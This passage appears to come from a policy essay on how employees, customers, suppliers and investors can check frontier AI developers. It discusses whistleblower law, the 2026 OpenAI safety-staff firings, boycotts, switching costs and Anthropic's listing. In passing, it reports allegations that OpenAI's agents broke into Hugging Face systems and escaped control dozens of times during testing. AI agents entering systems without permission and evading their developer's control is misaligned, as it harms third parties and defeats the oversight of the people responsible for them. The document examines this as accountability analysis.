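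OpenAI responded to such criticism in 2024 by pointing to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee led by board members, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). A hotline can hide who is complaining, but it does not ensure that anyone acts on the complaint. In a small team, the details may also reveal who made it.

### Reporting to outsiders

A worker who reports a concern outside the company risks dismissal, a lawsuit and a reputation that puts off other employers. The report can also expose the company to bad publicity, an official investigation and the loss of trade secrets.

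In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked developers to stop banning criticism, to tolerate open criticism, to set up an anonymous channel to directors, regulators and independent experts, and not to retaliate against anyone who went public after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because those laws deal with illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

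OpenAI used to ask departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the thirteen, refused, expecting to give up about 85% of his family's wealth. After the press exposed the terms in May 2024, OpenAI dropped them and said it had never taken back anyone's earned shares. The threat had presumably still kept some people quiet.

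Reports work best when they reach an office with power over the company. Fortune reported that in April 2025, former OpenAI employees asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to halt the company's planned restructuring, warning that it would remove those officials' power to oversee OpenAI. The following month, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that its nonprofit parent would stay in control. Other groups had also lobbied against the plan, so the former employees were not solely responsible for the outcome. The attorneys general could respond because OpenAI's parent was a charity, and most AI developers have no charitable parent.

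California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* quotes current and former employees warning of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" in the very near term. It alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. If that is true, employees willing to talk may be the only people who can tell investigators which records to demand.

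### The OpenAI dismissals

OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff around 1 October 2026, two days after it signed the White House accord. Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the breach, and was negotiating a commitment among several companies to keep the reasoning of AI models readable. Jasmine Wang managed safety programmes and, according to the three, had coined the word "pacing" for slowing AI development.

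OpenAI said that all three researchers had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes a statement in which the company called this a "breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns. OpenAI told NPR that each had broken the rules more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) also quotes an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

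OpenAI had reasons to be nervous about leaks. Bloomberg reported that some of the information concerned the design of the company's infrastructure. Police had also recently arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026).

The researchers deny sharing confidential information, and each describes a different reason for the dismissal. Korbak says OpenAI told him, without giving details or putting anything in writing, that it objected to how he had communicated with METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a post in which he wrote, "Talking to METR was my job." Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI told Wang that the problem was an executive's email account.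 She says the company had given her access to it for recruiting and failed to remove that access when she asked.

In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026) accuse OpenAI of promising to share information with evaluators and then firing people for sharing it. Between them, they have worked at a leading developer and helped whistleblowers, so they are not neutral, but the timing they point to is awkward for OpenAI.

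Nobody outside OpenAI has enough evidence to settle this. The three different reasons given for the dismissals could be real violations or pretexts. OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had set their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety group Redwood Research, to delete automatically, so the messages that could show whether they committed the violations may no longer exist. The researchers worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR, but in November it invited METR in as an embedded evaluator.

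The dismissals can still silence people even if OpenAI was entirely justified. An employee who does not know which conversation with an evaluator led to Korbak's dismissal will probably talk to evaluators less. OpenAI could fix much of this with little effort by publishing a rule on what staff may tell evaluators.

In 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI much more capable than people. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* relays Aschenbrenner's account that he had sent the board a memo criticising the company's security, and that OpenAI later fired him for sharing a planning document with outside researchers. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal.

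### What the law protects

The three researchers may have no legal protection even if they are telling the truth. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, who explains that California law protects people who report to the government or inside their own company, but not those who report to private outsiders or the press. He also thinks the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to outside safety groups.

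SB 53, California's 2025 law on advanced AI, protects some reports about conduct that is dangerous but legal. A developer may not punish certain employees for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or use a contract to stop them from reporting it. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as an AI model helping to make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

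The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send the person who reported a problem monthly updates, and brief directors every quarter. In outline, California law works like this:

| What the employee reports, and to whom | Protection against dismissal |
|---|---|
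| A suspected breach of the law, to a public authority or to a manager | Yes, for any employee |
| A lawful but potentially catastrophic danger, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager | Yes, if dealing with such risks is part of the employee's job |
| The same danger, reported by an employee in another role | Probably not |
| A lawful danger too small or too gradual to count as catastrophic | Generally not |
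| Any of these, to an outside evaluator or a journalist | Generally not |

For example, a chatbot that slightly worsens many users' mental health would probably fall in the fourth row. A researcher who trains models and notices something alarming might fall in the third. Even a protected report may achieve nothing, because the attorney general cannot necessarily stop legal conduct.

The lawsuit against OpenAI could change this. It treats reckless testing as a public nuisance and an unfair business practice, both of which California already prohibits. If the courts agree, employees who report similar testing will be reporting a breach of the law, and the protection in the first row will cover them whatever their job.

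In May 2025, senators from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which went to committee. It would protect people nationwide who report a substantial and specific danger from AI to the authorities, Congress or their managers, and employees could not waive that protection. Without the act, federal law mostly protects reports of illegal conduct. Trade-secret law similarly lets employees disclose secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected breach of the law.

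The European Union's whistleblower rules protect reports to a wider range of recipients. They sometimes protect a person who goes directly to the press about an imminent danger to the public, though the report must still concern a breach of EU law.

Confidentiality agreements therefore still deter people from telling outsiders about dangers that break no law. The usual practice of granting employees shares that vest over several years also deters them, even if the company never threatens the shares they have already earned. A researcher granted $4 million of shares that vest evenly over four years would lose $3 million if the company fired her after one year.

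Bullock's worry about outside groups is reasonable, since an employee who sends model designs to a friend at a nonprofit might be helping a rival or a foreign spy, whatever her motives. But this is a weaker argument against protecting reports to embedded evaluators, whom the developer has chosen to trust with its secrets. Legislators could add these evaluators to the list of lawful recipients without protecting leaks to anyone else.

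### Resigning

A worker who resigns gives up her salary, any unvested shares, and her access to what goes on inside the company. The company loses her skills and may have to explain why she left.

Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic showed how much attention a resignation can attract. AP's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that 100 million people had seen his posts within two days. According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), the total soon reached 169 million, about 28 times as many as had seen Jan Leike's posts when he left OpenAI in 2024. Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

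Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. He then published a plan for Anthropic to keep building more capable models while inviting in embedded evaluators. The plan came out four days after Coxon resigned, but the Hugging Face breach had helped prompt both, so it is hard to say how much difference the resignation made. A chief executive who already agrees with his critics is also unlikely to change course because of one more.

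Some people resign because they expect outsiders to take them more seriously. When Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, left OpenAI in October 2024, he complained of growing limits on what he could publish. He also wrote that people often dismissed the industry's warnings about AI as hype, Fortune (2024) reported. After leaving, he could speak more freely but could no longer see unreleased models. Developers replace their models every few months, so a former employee's inside knowledge quickly goes out of date.

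Resignations leave a company without its most worried people. In May 2024 Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who had co-led the superalignment team, left OpenAI. The company then disbanded the team and spread its work across other groups, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). By August, nearly half of the staff who worked on the long-term risks of very capable AI had gone, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024). Hirschman warned about this effect. People who stayed had fewer colleagues to back them up, and the next person to object would have looked more isolated.

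Leike went to Anthropic, so safety research did not lose his skills. But moving a worker's skills to another employer helps only if that employer uses them better than the old one did.

### Refusing together

Collective refusal is the most powerful thing workers can do, because a developer could not easily replace three hundred researchers at once. If only one researcher refuses a task, the developer can replace that person or give the task to someone else. As far as anyone outside the companies knows, AI researchers have never used collective refusal to stop the training of a model.

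In July 2026, AI company staff took a milder form of collective action by signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development. They wrote that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) counted 1,134 signatures at launch, and the number later rose to 1,171.

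The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist. An employee runs little risk by signing what the chief executive has signed, so the number of names is weaker evidence of courage than it might seem. The signatories also did not promise to refuse any work.

Still, the statement could make a later refusal easier. A researcher may be willing to stop work if enough colleagues do, but not if she might be the only one. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at the developer Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because the statement helped to establish "common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. The signers can now see who else is worried. So that nobody has to stop first, they could go further and make a conditional pledge, in which each promises to stop a particular kind of work only once, say, 300 others have promised the same.

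Google's history shows that refusal can work, at least for a while. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025. When employees occupied offices in April 2024 to protest against a cloud-computing contract with Israel, Google fired about fifty people.

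A union can keep up pressure for longer than a petition. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that about 300 of Google DeepMind's staff in London were trying to join the Communication Workers Union, largely because of Google's military work. But recognition would give them little say over that work. If a British employer will not recognise a union voluntarily, the law can force it to bargain, but only over pay, hours and holidays. American law protects employees who act together over their own pay and conditions, but leaves most decisions about products to management. It does not protect supervisors, who include many senior researchers. A union that wanted a say over releases would have to win it by bargaining.

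Less specialised workers have much less bargaining power. In September 2025 *Wired* reported that more than 200 contractors who rated the answers of Google's AI products had lost their jobs during a dispute over pay and conditions. According to documents *Wired* had seen, their employer was using their ratings to train an AI system that could do the rating instead.

Researchers at the top of the industry have a lot to gain from their company's success, which makes it easier for them to decide that a risk is acceptable. Suppose an employee owns $5 million of shares in a developer, and a six-month delay would cut the value of those shares by 10%. Supporting the delay would cost her $500,000. She might support it anyway, particularly if she thinks an accident could make the shares worthless. In November 2023, almost all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless the board reinstated the chief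 executive it had dismissed.

Wealth can also make people more independent. Someone who can sell $5 million of shares can afford to resign or pay a lawyer. A developer that wanted its staff to speak freely could let them sell earned shares early, and let anyone it dismissed after a safety complaint keep their unearned shares.

### When AI writes the code

AI now writes most of the code at the leading developers, and *Pacing the Frontier* says these companies believe they may be close to automating AI research itself. If they are right, they will need fewer people, and a strike would disrupt their work less because AI agents could continue much of it.

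The people who remain might nevertheless become more valuable. Suppose a developer once needed 1,000 engineers and now does the same work with 200. Each engineer now accounts for five times as much of the output, so losing one disrupts the work more. It is also easier to organise 200 people than 1,000.

Whether this gives each of them more leverage depends on how quickly someone else can take over. If a departing engineer used to take 26 weeks to replace, the company lost up to 26 weeks of one person's work. If each engineer now does the work of five, but AI agents can brief a successor in two weeks, the company loses the equivalent of ten weeks of one person's work at the old pace, less than half as much as before. An engineer's leverage would grow only if replacing her still took more than about five weeks. That could be true of the few people who decide which experiments are worth running,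 but it seems unlikely for most others.

A smaller staff also means fewer witnesses. When engineers wrote the code themselves, several would usually have known if a safety test was skipped. If AI agents run the tests and one manager reads the summary, she may be the only person who could object, and she may not know that a test was skipped.

So researchers may not have this leverage for long, but they could use it now to win protections that don't depend on how much code they write. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person to answer for every important decision, including the standing instructions that AI agents carry out. If the law required a qualified employee to sign off on each major training run, and protected anyone who refused, the company would still need that employee's consent even if AI did all the other work.

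## Customers and suppliers who can walk away

A developer still has to sell its models and buy chips and computing power, however much of its work it automates. Its customers and suppliers can refuse to deal with it, and a customer who leaves doesn't risk her career the way a worker who leaves does.

### When a threat to leave is credible

Suppose a firm spends $10 million a year on one developer's models, and a rival offers equal quality for $8 million. Switching would cost the firm $3 million once, mostly for engineers to adapt and retest its software. Over two years, the firm would pay $20 million if it stayed and $19 million if it left, including the switching cost, so the developer should take a threat to leave seriously. But if switching cost $5 million, leaving would come to $21 million and the threat would be a bluff. Leaving would then save money only if the price gap lasted more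 than two and a half years, which is a long time in AI.

Even if the firm can credibly threaten to leave, it gets a discount smaller than the full price gap. If switching costs $3 million, a price cut of just over $500,000 a year makes staying cheaper than leaving, so the developer can still charge nearly $1.5 million a year more than its rival.

A single customer of this size also matters little to a big developer. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on competition in AI, puts OpenAI's revenue in February 2026 at $25 billion a year and its paying business customers at more than nine million. Losing $10 million would reduce that revenue by 0.04%. A hundred such firms buying together would account for 4%, enough for a chief executive to notice. American hospitals already buy many of their supplies through joint purchasing groups, which could demand evidence of safety testing before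 any member used a medical model. The groups would need careful legal advice, because competition law can treat an agreement among rivals to refuse a supplier as an illegal boycott.

### What buyers put in contracts

A large buyer can also use its leverage to get better terms instead of leaving. Four kinds of term bear on whether it can check a developer:

| Term | What the buyer gets | Where it usually stops |
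|---|---|---|
| Audit right | Permission to examine the developer's controls | The developer often supplies a standard security report instead |
| Incident notice | A prompt warning when something goes wrong | It covers breaches of the buyer's own data |
| Indemnity | The developer pays if somebody sues the buyer over the model | It mainly covers copyright claims |
| Limit on data use | A promise not to train on the buyer's data | It protects the buyer's secrets, whatever the model does to others |

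An ordinary incident clause would probably not have entitled OpenAI's customers to notice of the Hugging Face breach, because the systems its agents broke into belonged to someone else. Buyers could ask for notice whenever a developer's models enter anybody's systems without permission. This would be a small burden for an honest developer, and it would give customers a reason to leave soon after the breach.

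The law can also require such terms, so that buyers don't have to use up their bargaining power to get them. Since January 2025 the European Union has required banks and other financial firms to secure audit rights, and to plan how they would leave, when a technology supplier supports a critical part of their business. A developer that refuses these terms loses the critical work of every bank in the EU. The rule therefore has much the same effect as joint purchasing, but buyers don't have to organise it.

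Individual subscribers get none of this. They accept the developer's standard terms, and if they dislike them they can only stop paying.

### Harm that falls on strangers

A threat to leave protects only what the buyer cares about. Suppose the rival now also charges $10 million, but has a safer model. The firm's current model does an expected $5 million of harm a year to strangers and $100,000 to the firm itself. Switching would cost $3 million and prevent $10.2 million of harm over two years. But only $200,000 of that harm would fall on the firm, so it doesn't switch.

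The threat to leave can even do harm. If the rival in the first example could charge $8 million because it had skipped expensive safety tests, its lower price would put pressure on the more careful developer to skip them too.

One remedy is to let outsiders harmed by an AI system sue the company that bought it. Companies demanded copyright indemnities because an artist whose work a model had copied might sue the company that published the result. Through these indemnities, developers now bear some of the cost of harm to people with whom they have no contract. If people harmed by a bank's AI agent could sue the bank as easily, the bank would presumably examine the agent more carefully before buying it.

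Companies that build AI systems also tend to consult the people who bring in revenue. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) compared official guidance on consulting outsiders with what companies do. Most of the 29 organisations whose guidance they read wanted people affected by AI to have a say in its design. They also surveyed 130 people who build AI systems and interviewed ten of them. Typical users took part in 58% of cases. Only 4% of respondents had involved the general public, although 28% said their system affected it. Similarly, only 11% had involved affected people who didn't use the system, although 32% said their system affected such people.

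Kallina and colleagues also tested whether developers were more likely to involve a group when they expected their system to affect it, and found no significant difference. Even users mostly came in late to try a prototype, and by then they could change the interface but not the system's purpose. One interviewee, who had warned managers of serious risks to a vulnerable group, said the managers would do "a bit" if bad press threatened the company's numbers.

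Most respondents came from a website that pays people to take surveys, and they worked for many kinds of company, so the study is better evidence about the industry as a whole than about the few leading developers. But the leading developers also depend on revenue, and training a larger model gives them no new reason to consult people who will never pay for it.

### Switching in late 2026

The leading models remain close in ability, and prices are falling. On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 at 20% below the price of the version it replaced. Firms can also turn to open-weight models, such as the Kimi series from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which anyone can download and run. These trail the best models by some months, but no developer can raise the price of a copy that a firm already has. (This kind of exit also moves the work to a model that nobody can recall.)

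Many firms already buy from several developers. A chart in the opinion article *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network* (Messer, 2026) shows the share of large companies using three or more model families rising from 68% to 81%. A firm can threaten to leave much more convincingly if it already has a contract with a rival and staff who know the rival's models.

Replacing a model inside working software is harder. Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, reports an October survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Of these, 47% said their company had replaced the model in a working system within the past year. Among that group:

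- 70% needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 36% needed more than a month.
- 13% found it almost effortless.
- 45% either had to rework the application because it performed worse, or went back to the old model.

Companies that expected the most trouble probably didn't try to switch, so switching may be harder than these figures suggest. Engineers write instructions, tools and tests around the behavior of one model, and an equally capable model may respond differently. PayPal found that it had to repeat fine-tuning, the extra training that suits a model to one company's work, for each new model. It decided to do less fine-tuning, which makes it easier to change suppliers later.

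Long contracts with cloud companies make leaving even harder. A firm often commits to spending a certain amount with one cloud company over several years in return for a discount, and models it buys through that cloud can count towards the total. Suppose the firm in the first example buys its $10 million of models this way and has nothing else to spend the commitment on. It would still have to pay the $10 million if it left, so switching to the rival would cost it an extra $8 million.

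Bundling has a similar effect, because a firm saves nothing by rejecting an assistant that comes with software it has to buy anyway. *Monopoly Power Is the Elephant in the Room in the AI Debate* (von Thun, 2023) warned that Microsoft and Google could tie users to their AI by building it into office software and search. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies, said both were doing so by 2025.

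Some business customers use a developer's models to build products that compete with the developer's own. *The Inference Bottleneck* models the developer's incentive to give these customers worse service than its own products get. Using assumed values, it predicts a larger gap in service at OpenAI than the paper's earlier draft suggested, but nobody has measured the gap. Still, these customers may hesitate to complain about safety to a developer that can slow down their service.

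### Subscribers leave for better models

Individuals can switch far more easily. *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes how Mark Egan of Harvard Business School and three colleagues studied American card payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. In April 2026, only 2.9% of consumers paid for any of these companies' services. Depending on the company, 20% to 45% of subscribers were still paying a year after they started. *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) reports that the economists found people see the services as close substitutes and are much less loyal to any one company than to AI itself.

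CBS News reports that the bank PNC, by contrast, found AI subscriptions "getting stickier", with an average length of seven months. The two findings may both be right, because an average of seven months is compatible with most subscribers leaving within a year.

The reasons subscribers leave matter more than how often they leave. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *哈佛研究：美国仅2.9%消费者为AI付费，ChatGPT等一年留存率暴跌超5成* (2026) gives two further results from Egan's paper. A 10% price rise would cut the number of paying users by about 46%. When OpenAI or Anthropic released a stronger model, the share of users who switched to it from a competitor or renewed their subscription rose by about 25% that month.

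So subscribers punish developers heavily for falling behind on price or ability. A developer that delays a model by three months for extra testing risks losing subscribers to whoever releases first, so their freedom to leave discourages caution. Card records can't show why anyone switched, and they leave out free users and companies, but nothing in them suggests that many people choose a chatbot for its developer's safety record.

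### The ChatGPT boycott

Customers sometimes leave on principle. At the end of February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon, whose terms on surveillance and autonomous weapons Anthropic had refused. ChatGPT users called for a boycott on Reddit and X, and some posted instructions for moving to Claude. The best early data is in Sensor Tower's *ChatGPT uninstalls surge amidst deal with US Department of War* (2026). The number of Americans deleting the ChatGPT app nearly quadrupled on 28 February from the day before, and averaged three times its usual level through 3 March. Claude rose to first place in Apple's App Store on the weekend of 28 February.

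OpenAI kept the contract but responded within days. *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by 3 March the company was seeking to add an explicit ban on using its AI for domestic surveillance of Americans. *OpenAI changes course on Pentagon deal following backlash* reports that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency could not use the models unless the parties changed the contract again. But the ban covered only "intentionally" spying on Americans and kept the phrase "consistent with applicable laws", so what it prohibits depends largely on how government lawyers read those laws.

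The boycott probably cost OpenAI very little money. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* offers a rough guess based on ten million users leaving, 5% of them paying subscribers. At $20 a month each, those 500,000 subscribers would have paid $120 million a year, or 0.4% of OpenAI's target of about $30 billion. The real number of cancellations is unknown. Deleting an app doesn't cancel a subscription, and the campaign's count of 1.2 million supporters is also a poor guide. A commenter on the forum post *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT* noticed that the count seemed to include everyone who had ticked any box on the campaign's website, and "I cancelled my subscription" was only one of the boxes.

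The effect also didn't last, as far as anyone can measure. Claude's share of the visits that chatbots send to other websites more than doubled in March, to 2.91%, then slipped to 2.66% in April, according to TechRadar's *New figures claim ChatGPT usage at all time low* (2026). In May the ChatGPT app passed a billion monthly users, faster than any other mobile app, according to Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 report* (2026).

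The boycott doesn't fully explain Claude's rise, either. ChatGPT was already losing market share in early February (Nolan, 2026, *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap*). Claude had also climbed from 42nd place into the App Store's top ten after Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, weeks before the Pentagon deal (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store*).

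OpenAI changed the contract before it could have known how much revenue it would lose, so it probably worried more about its reputation, including among its own staff. The protesters had two unusual advantages. Anyone could understand the issue from a headline, and a comparable product was available from a company that had just taken the opposite position. Customers protesting a flaw in how a developer monitors its unreleased models would have neither advantage.

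### Cloud and chip companies

Suppliers have much more leverage over AI developers than customers do. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a law article, describes how few suppliers there are. Nvidia designed between 80% and 95% of the graphics chips used for AI, by estimates now a few years old. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate cloud computing. Open-weight models don't reduce the suppliers' leverage, the article argues, because they run on the same chips and clouds.

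A bank can replace its AI model in weeks or months, but a developer that lost its main source of computing might not find enough chips elsewhere to keep training its largest models. Its main computing supplier can therefore threaten it with far more harm than any auditor, employee or customer can.

Cloud companies have cut off customers before. Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler in January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, and Parler was offline for about a month. In September 2025 Microsoft withdrew some services from an Israeli military intelligence unit, after the *Guardian* reported that the unit had used Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft acted for the benefit of people who were not its customers, but it took a newspaper investigation and protests by its own staff to make it do so. The *Guardian* also reported that the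 unit planned to move the data to Amazon.

Neither customer was important to its supplier's income, whereas a leading AI developer places orders worth many billions. But a chip shortage makes refusing a customer less costly, for the reason Galbraith gave. During a boom, Nvidia could turn away a reckless developer and sell the same chips to the next company in the queue. Suppliers that want to be strict therefore lose the least money by it when AI development is moving fastest.

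Customers and suppliers have so far used their leverage mostly for commercial ends. When Amazon announced in 2023 that it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, Anthropic committed to using Amazon's cloud and chips and gave Amazon's engineers privileged access to its models, von Thun observed. In early 2025, Microsoft was entitled to 20% of OpenAI's revenue and could in effect block OpenAI's plan to restructure as a for-profit company, according to the AI Now Institute.

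Microsoft let the restructuring go ahead that October in return for a stake of about 27% and a promise that OpenAI would buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The agreement also requires an independent panel of experts to verify any claim by OpenAI to have built artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Microsoft had enough leverage as a supplier to impose this outside check, and the claim affected its own interests because its rights to OpenAI's technology depended partly on when OpenAI built such a system.

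The large cloud companies also develop models, which makes their motives hard to trust. Google rents computing power to Anthropic and sells Gemini, which competes with Anthropic's Claude. If Google cut Anthropic off and cited safety, many people would suspect, perhaps correctly, that it wanted to get rid of a competitor. A condition that applied to every developer would be more believable. For example, a cloud company could require an outside evaluation before anyone, including its own researchers, used more than a set amount of computing power for one training run.

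### Owners of training data

Developers also need text, images and recordings to train on, and they have often taken these without asking. Most of the owners have no contract to cancel, but copyright law lets them sue. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic could legally train its models on books it had bought, but could not keep a library of millions of pirated ones. That September, Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files.

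The authors got this much because the law already gave them a right and they sued as a group. But the settlement came years after Anthropic had downloaded the books, and Anthropic kept the models it had trained. The settlement also gave developers a reason to buy books rather than steal them, but it did not address concerns about what the models might do.

Data owners could get more by bargaining before training starts. One novelist has no leverage, because leaving out her book would hardly make a model worse. Prewitt (2025), in *Three Pathways to Distributed Power in the AI Economy*, proposes trusted organisations that would bargain over their members' data as unions bargain over wages. They would need data that developers can't get elsewhere, so material already on the open internet would give them little leverage. Prewitt imagines a country's public hospitals pooling their patients' records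 and using them to build a leading medical model of their own.

Prewitt admits that organisations that bargain over their members' data have had few major successes. The law gives them no clear form, and to bargain well they would sometimes have to override individual members' wishes. He also thinks specialised data is unlikely to be essential to the best general-purpose models. A hospital system that withheld its records would therefore hold back a developer's medical products more than its next big training run. But patients have more at stake than a fee for their data, because doctors may use the resulting model to treat them. Their representatives would have good reason to insist on seeing how often the model gives dangerous advice before handing over any records.

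## Investors and insurers with money at risk

When a developer causes a disaster, its investors' shares fall and its insurers have to pay claims, so both have a reason to look for risks beforehand. But neither can lose nearly as much as the public can.

### Votes, lawsuits and the price of capital

A shareholder who thinks a developer is reckless can vote against its directors, sue, or sell their shares. An investor with a seat on the board can also object before the company makes a decision.

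When investors sell their shares, it becomes more expensive for the developer to raise money. If worries about safety have cut its share price by 20%, a developer raising $50 billion from new shares has to issue a quarter more of them, which leaves its existing owners with a smaller part of the company. But a fall in price caused by worries about a delay has the same effect.

Some investors also own shares in other companies that an AI accident could harm. Suppose a pension fund owns 1% of every listed company, including a developer worth $100 billion. If an accident wiped out the developer and cost the other companies $1 trillion, the fund would lose $1 billion on the developer and $10 billion on everything else. It should therefore want more caution than investors who own only the developer.

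To act on this, the fund needs votes, which founders increasingly keep for themselves. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter. In 2025, 41% of companies that listed in the United States had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Accepting this hasn't hurt investors' returns. Since 1980, technology companies with several share classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years.

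### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, in what the Associated Press called the biggest such offering ever. It separated money from control almost completely, using five classes of shares:

| Class | Who holds it | Share of profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and others | Yes | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
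| F (one share) | A company that the seven co-founders own | No | 50.1% on general matters |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes most of the directors |
| E | Employees | No | Only on certain protections |

The seven founders control a share that carries 50.1% of the vote on a merger, so they would win even if every public shareholder opposed them. Issuing more stock would not change that. Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four founders can decide how to cast the share's votes. If no four agree, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The share lapses once the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven in it for 90 days.

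The founders control much more of Anthropic than they own. Each has about 240 million ordinary shares, and together they own roughly a tenth of the company. At the offer price of $83, each founder's holding was worth about $20 billion. They have all pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would leave each with about $4 billion and the same number of votes. This weakens their financial motive to rush, though each would still have a great deal of money at stake in the next model.

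The trust matters more for safety, because directors rather than shareholders oversee the company's managers. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* originally described it as five people with no financial interest in the company, who would choose a growing portion of the board. The trustees hold no shares and choose their own successors, and Anthropic pays them only for their service. Most of this fits Madison's principle that a check should be independent of those it checks, but the trustees rely on Anthropic for their fees and for nearly everything they know about its models.

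Anthropic's trustees can't stop a release themselves. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the company's filing gives them no authority over strategy or daily management. If the chief executive wanted to release a dangerous model and the board backed him, the trustees would have to find out, replace enough directors, and wait for the new board to overrule him, by which time the model would probably be out.

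Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. In October its four members were the head of a health charity, the head of a national-security think tank, a former Federal Reserve chairman, and a physicist.

Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, urges investors to test whether the power to pause a release would remain after a missed revenue target, though nobody can be sure until Anthropic misses one.

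Public shareholders do keep one unusual legal right. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against its stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Under Delaware law, anyone who owns $2 million of a listed company's stock, or about 24,000 Anthropic shares at the offer price, can sue to enforce this duty. But courts accept almost any informed decision by directors with no personal stake in it, and people the company harms cannot sue under this law unless they own shares.

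### OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI's investors don't choose its board either. Since the company restructured in October 2025, a charity called the OpenAI Foundation has appointed the directors. The foundation also kept about a quarter of the shares, so, unlike Anthropic's trust, it gains financially when the company does. Before allowing the restructuring, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured a promise that the foundation's safety committee could hold back a model. Anthropic's trustees have no such power. But when the deal closed, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so the two boards had little independence from each other.

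Mark Zuckerberg alone has over 60% of the votes at Meta, although he owns less than 15% of the shares, according to *Who Will Control AI?* (Renta, 2025). Unlike a founder of Anthropic, who has to persuade three others to get his way, Zuckerberg can act alone and vote out any director who resists him.

Shareholders without votes can still sue, but some states have made this harder. Delaware did so in 2025 after Zuckerberg and Elon Musk threatened to move their companies elsewhere, Renta reports. Texas, where Musk has moved SpaceX, now lets a listed company bar anyone who owns less than 3% of its shares from suing on its behalf. A 3% stake in a company worth $1 trillion would cost $30 billion.

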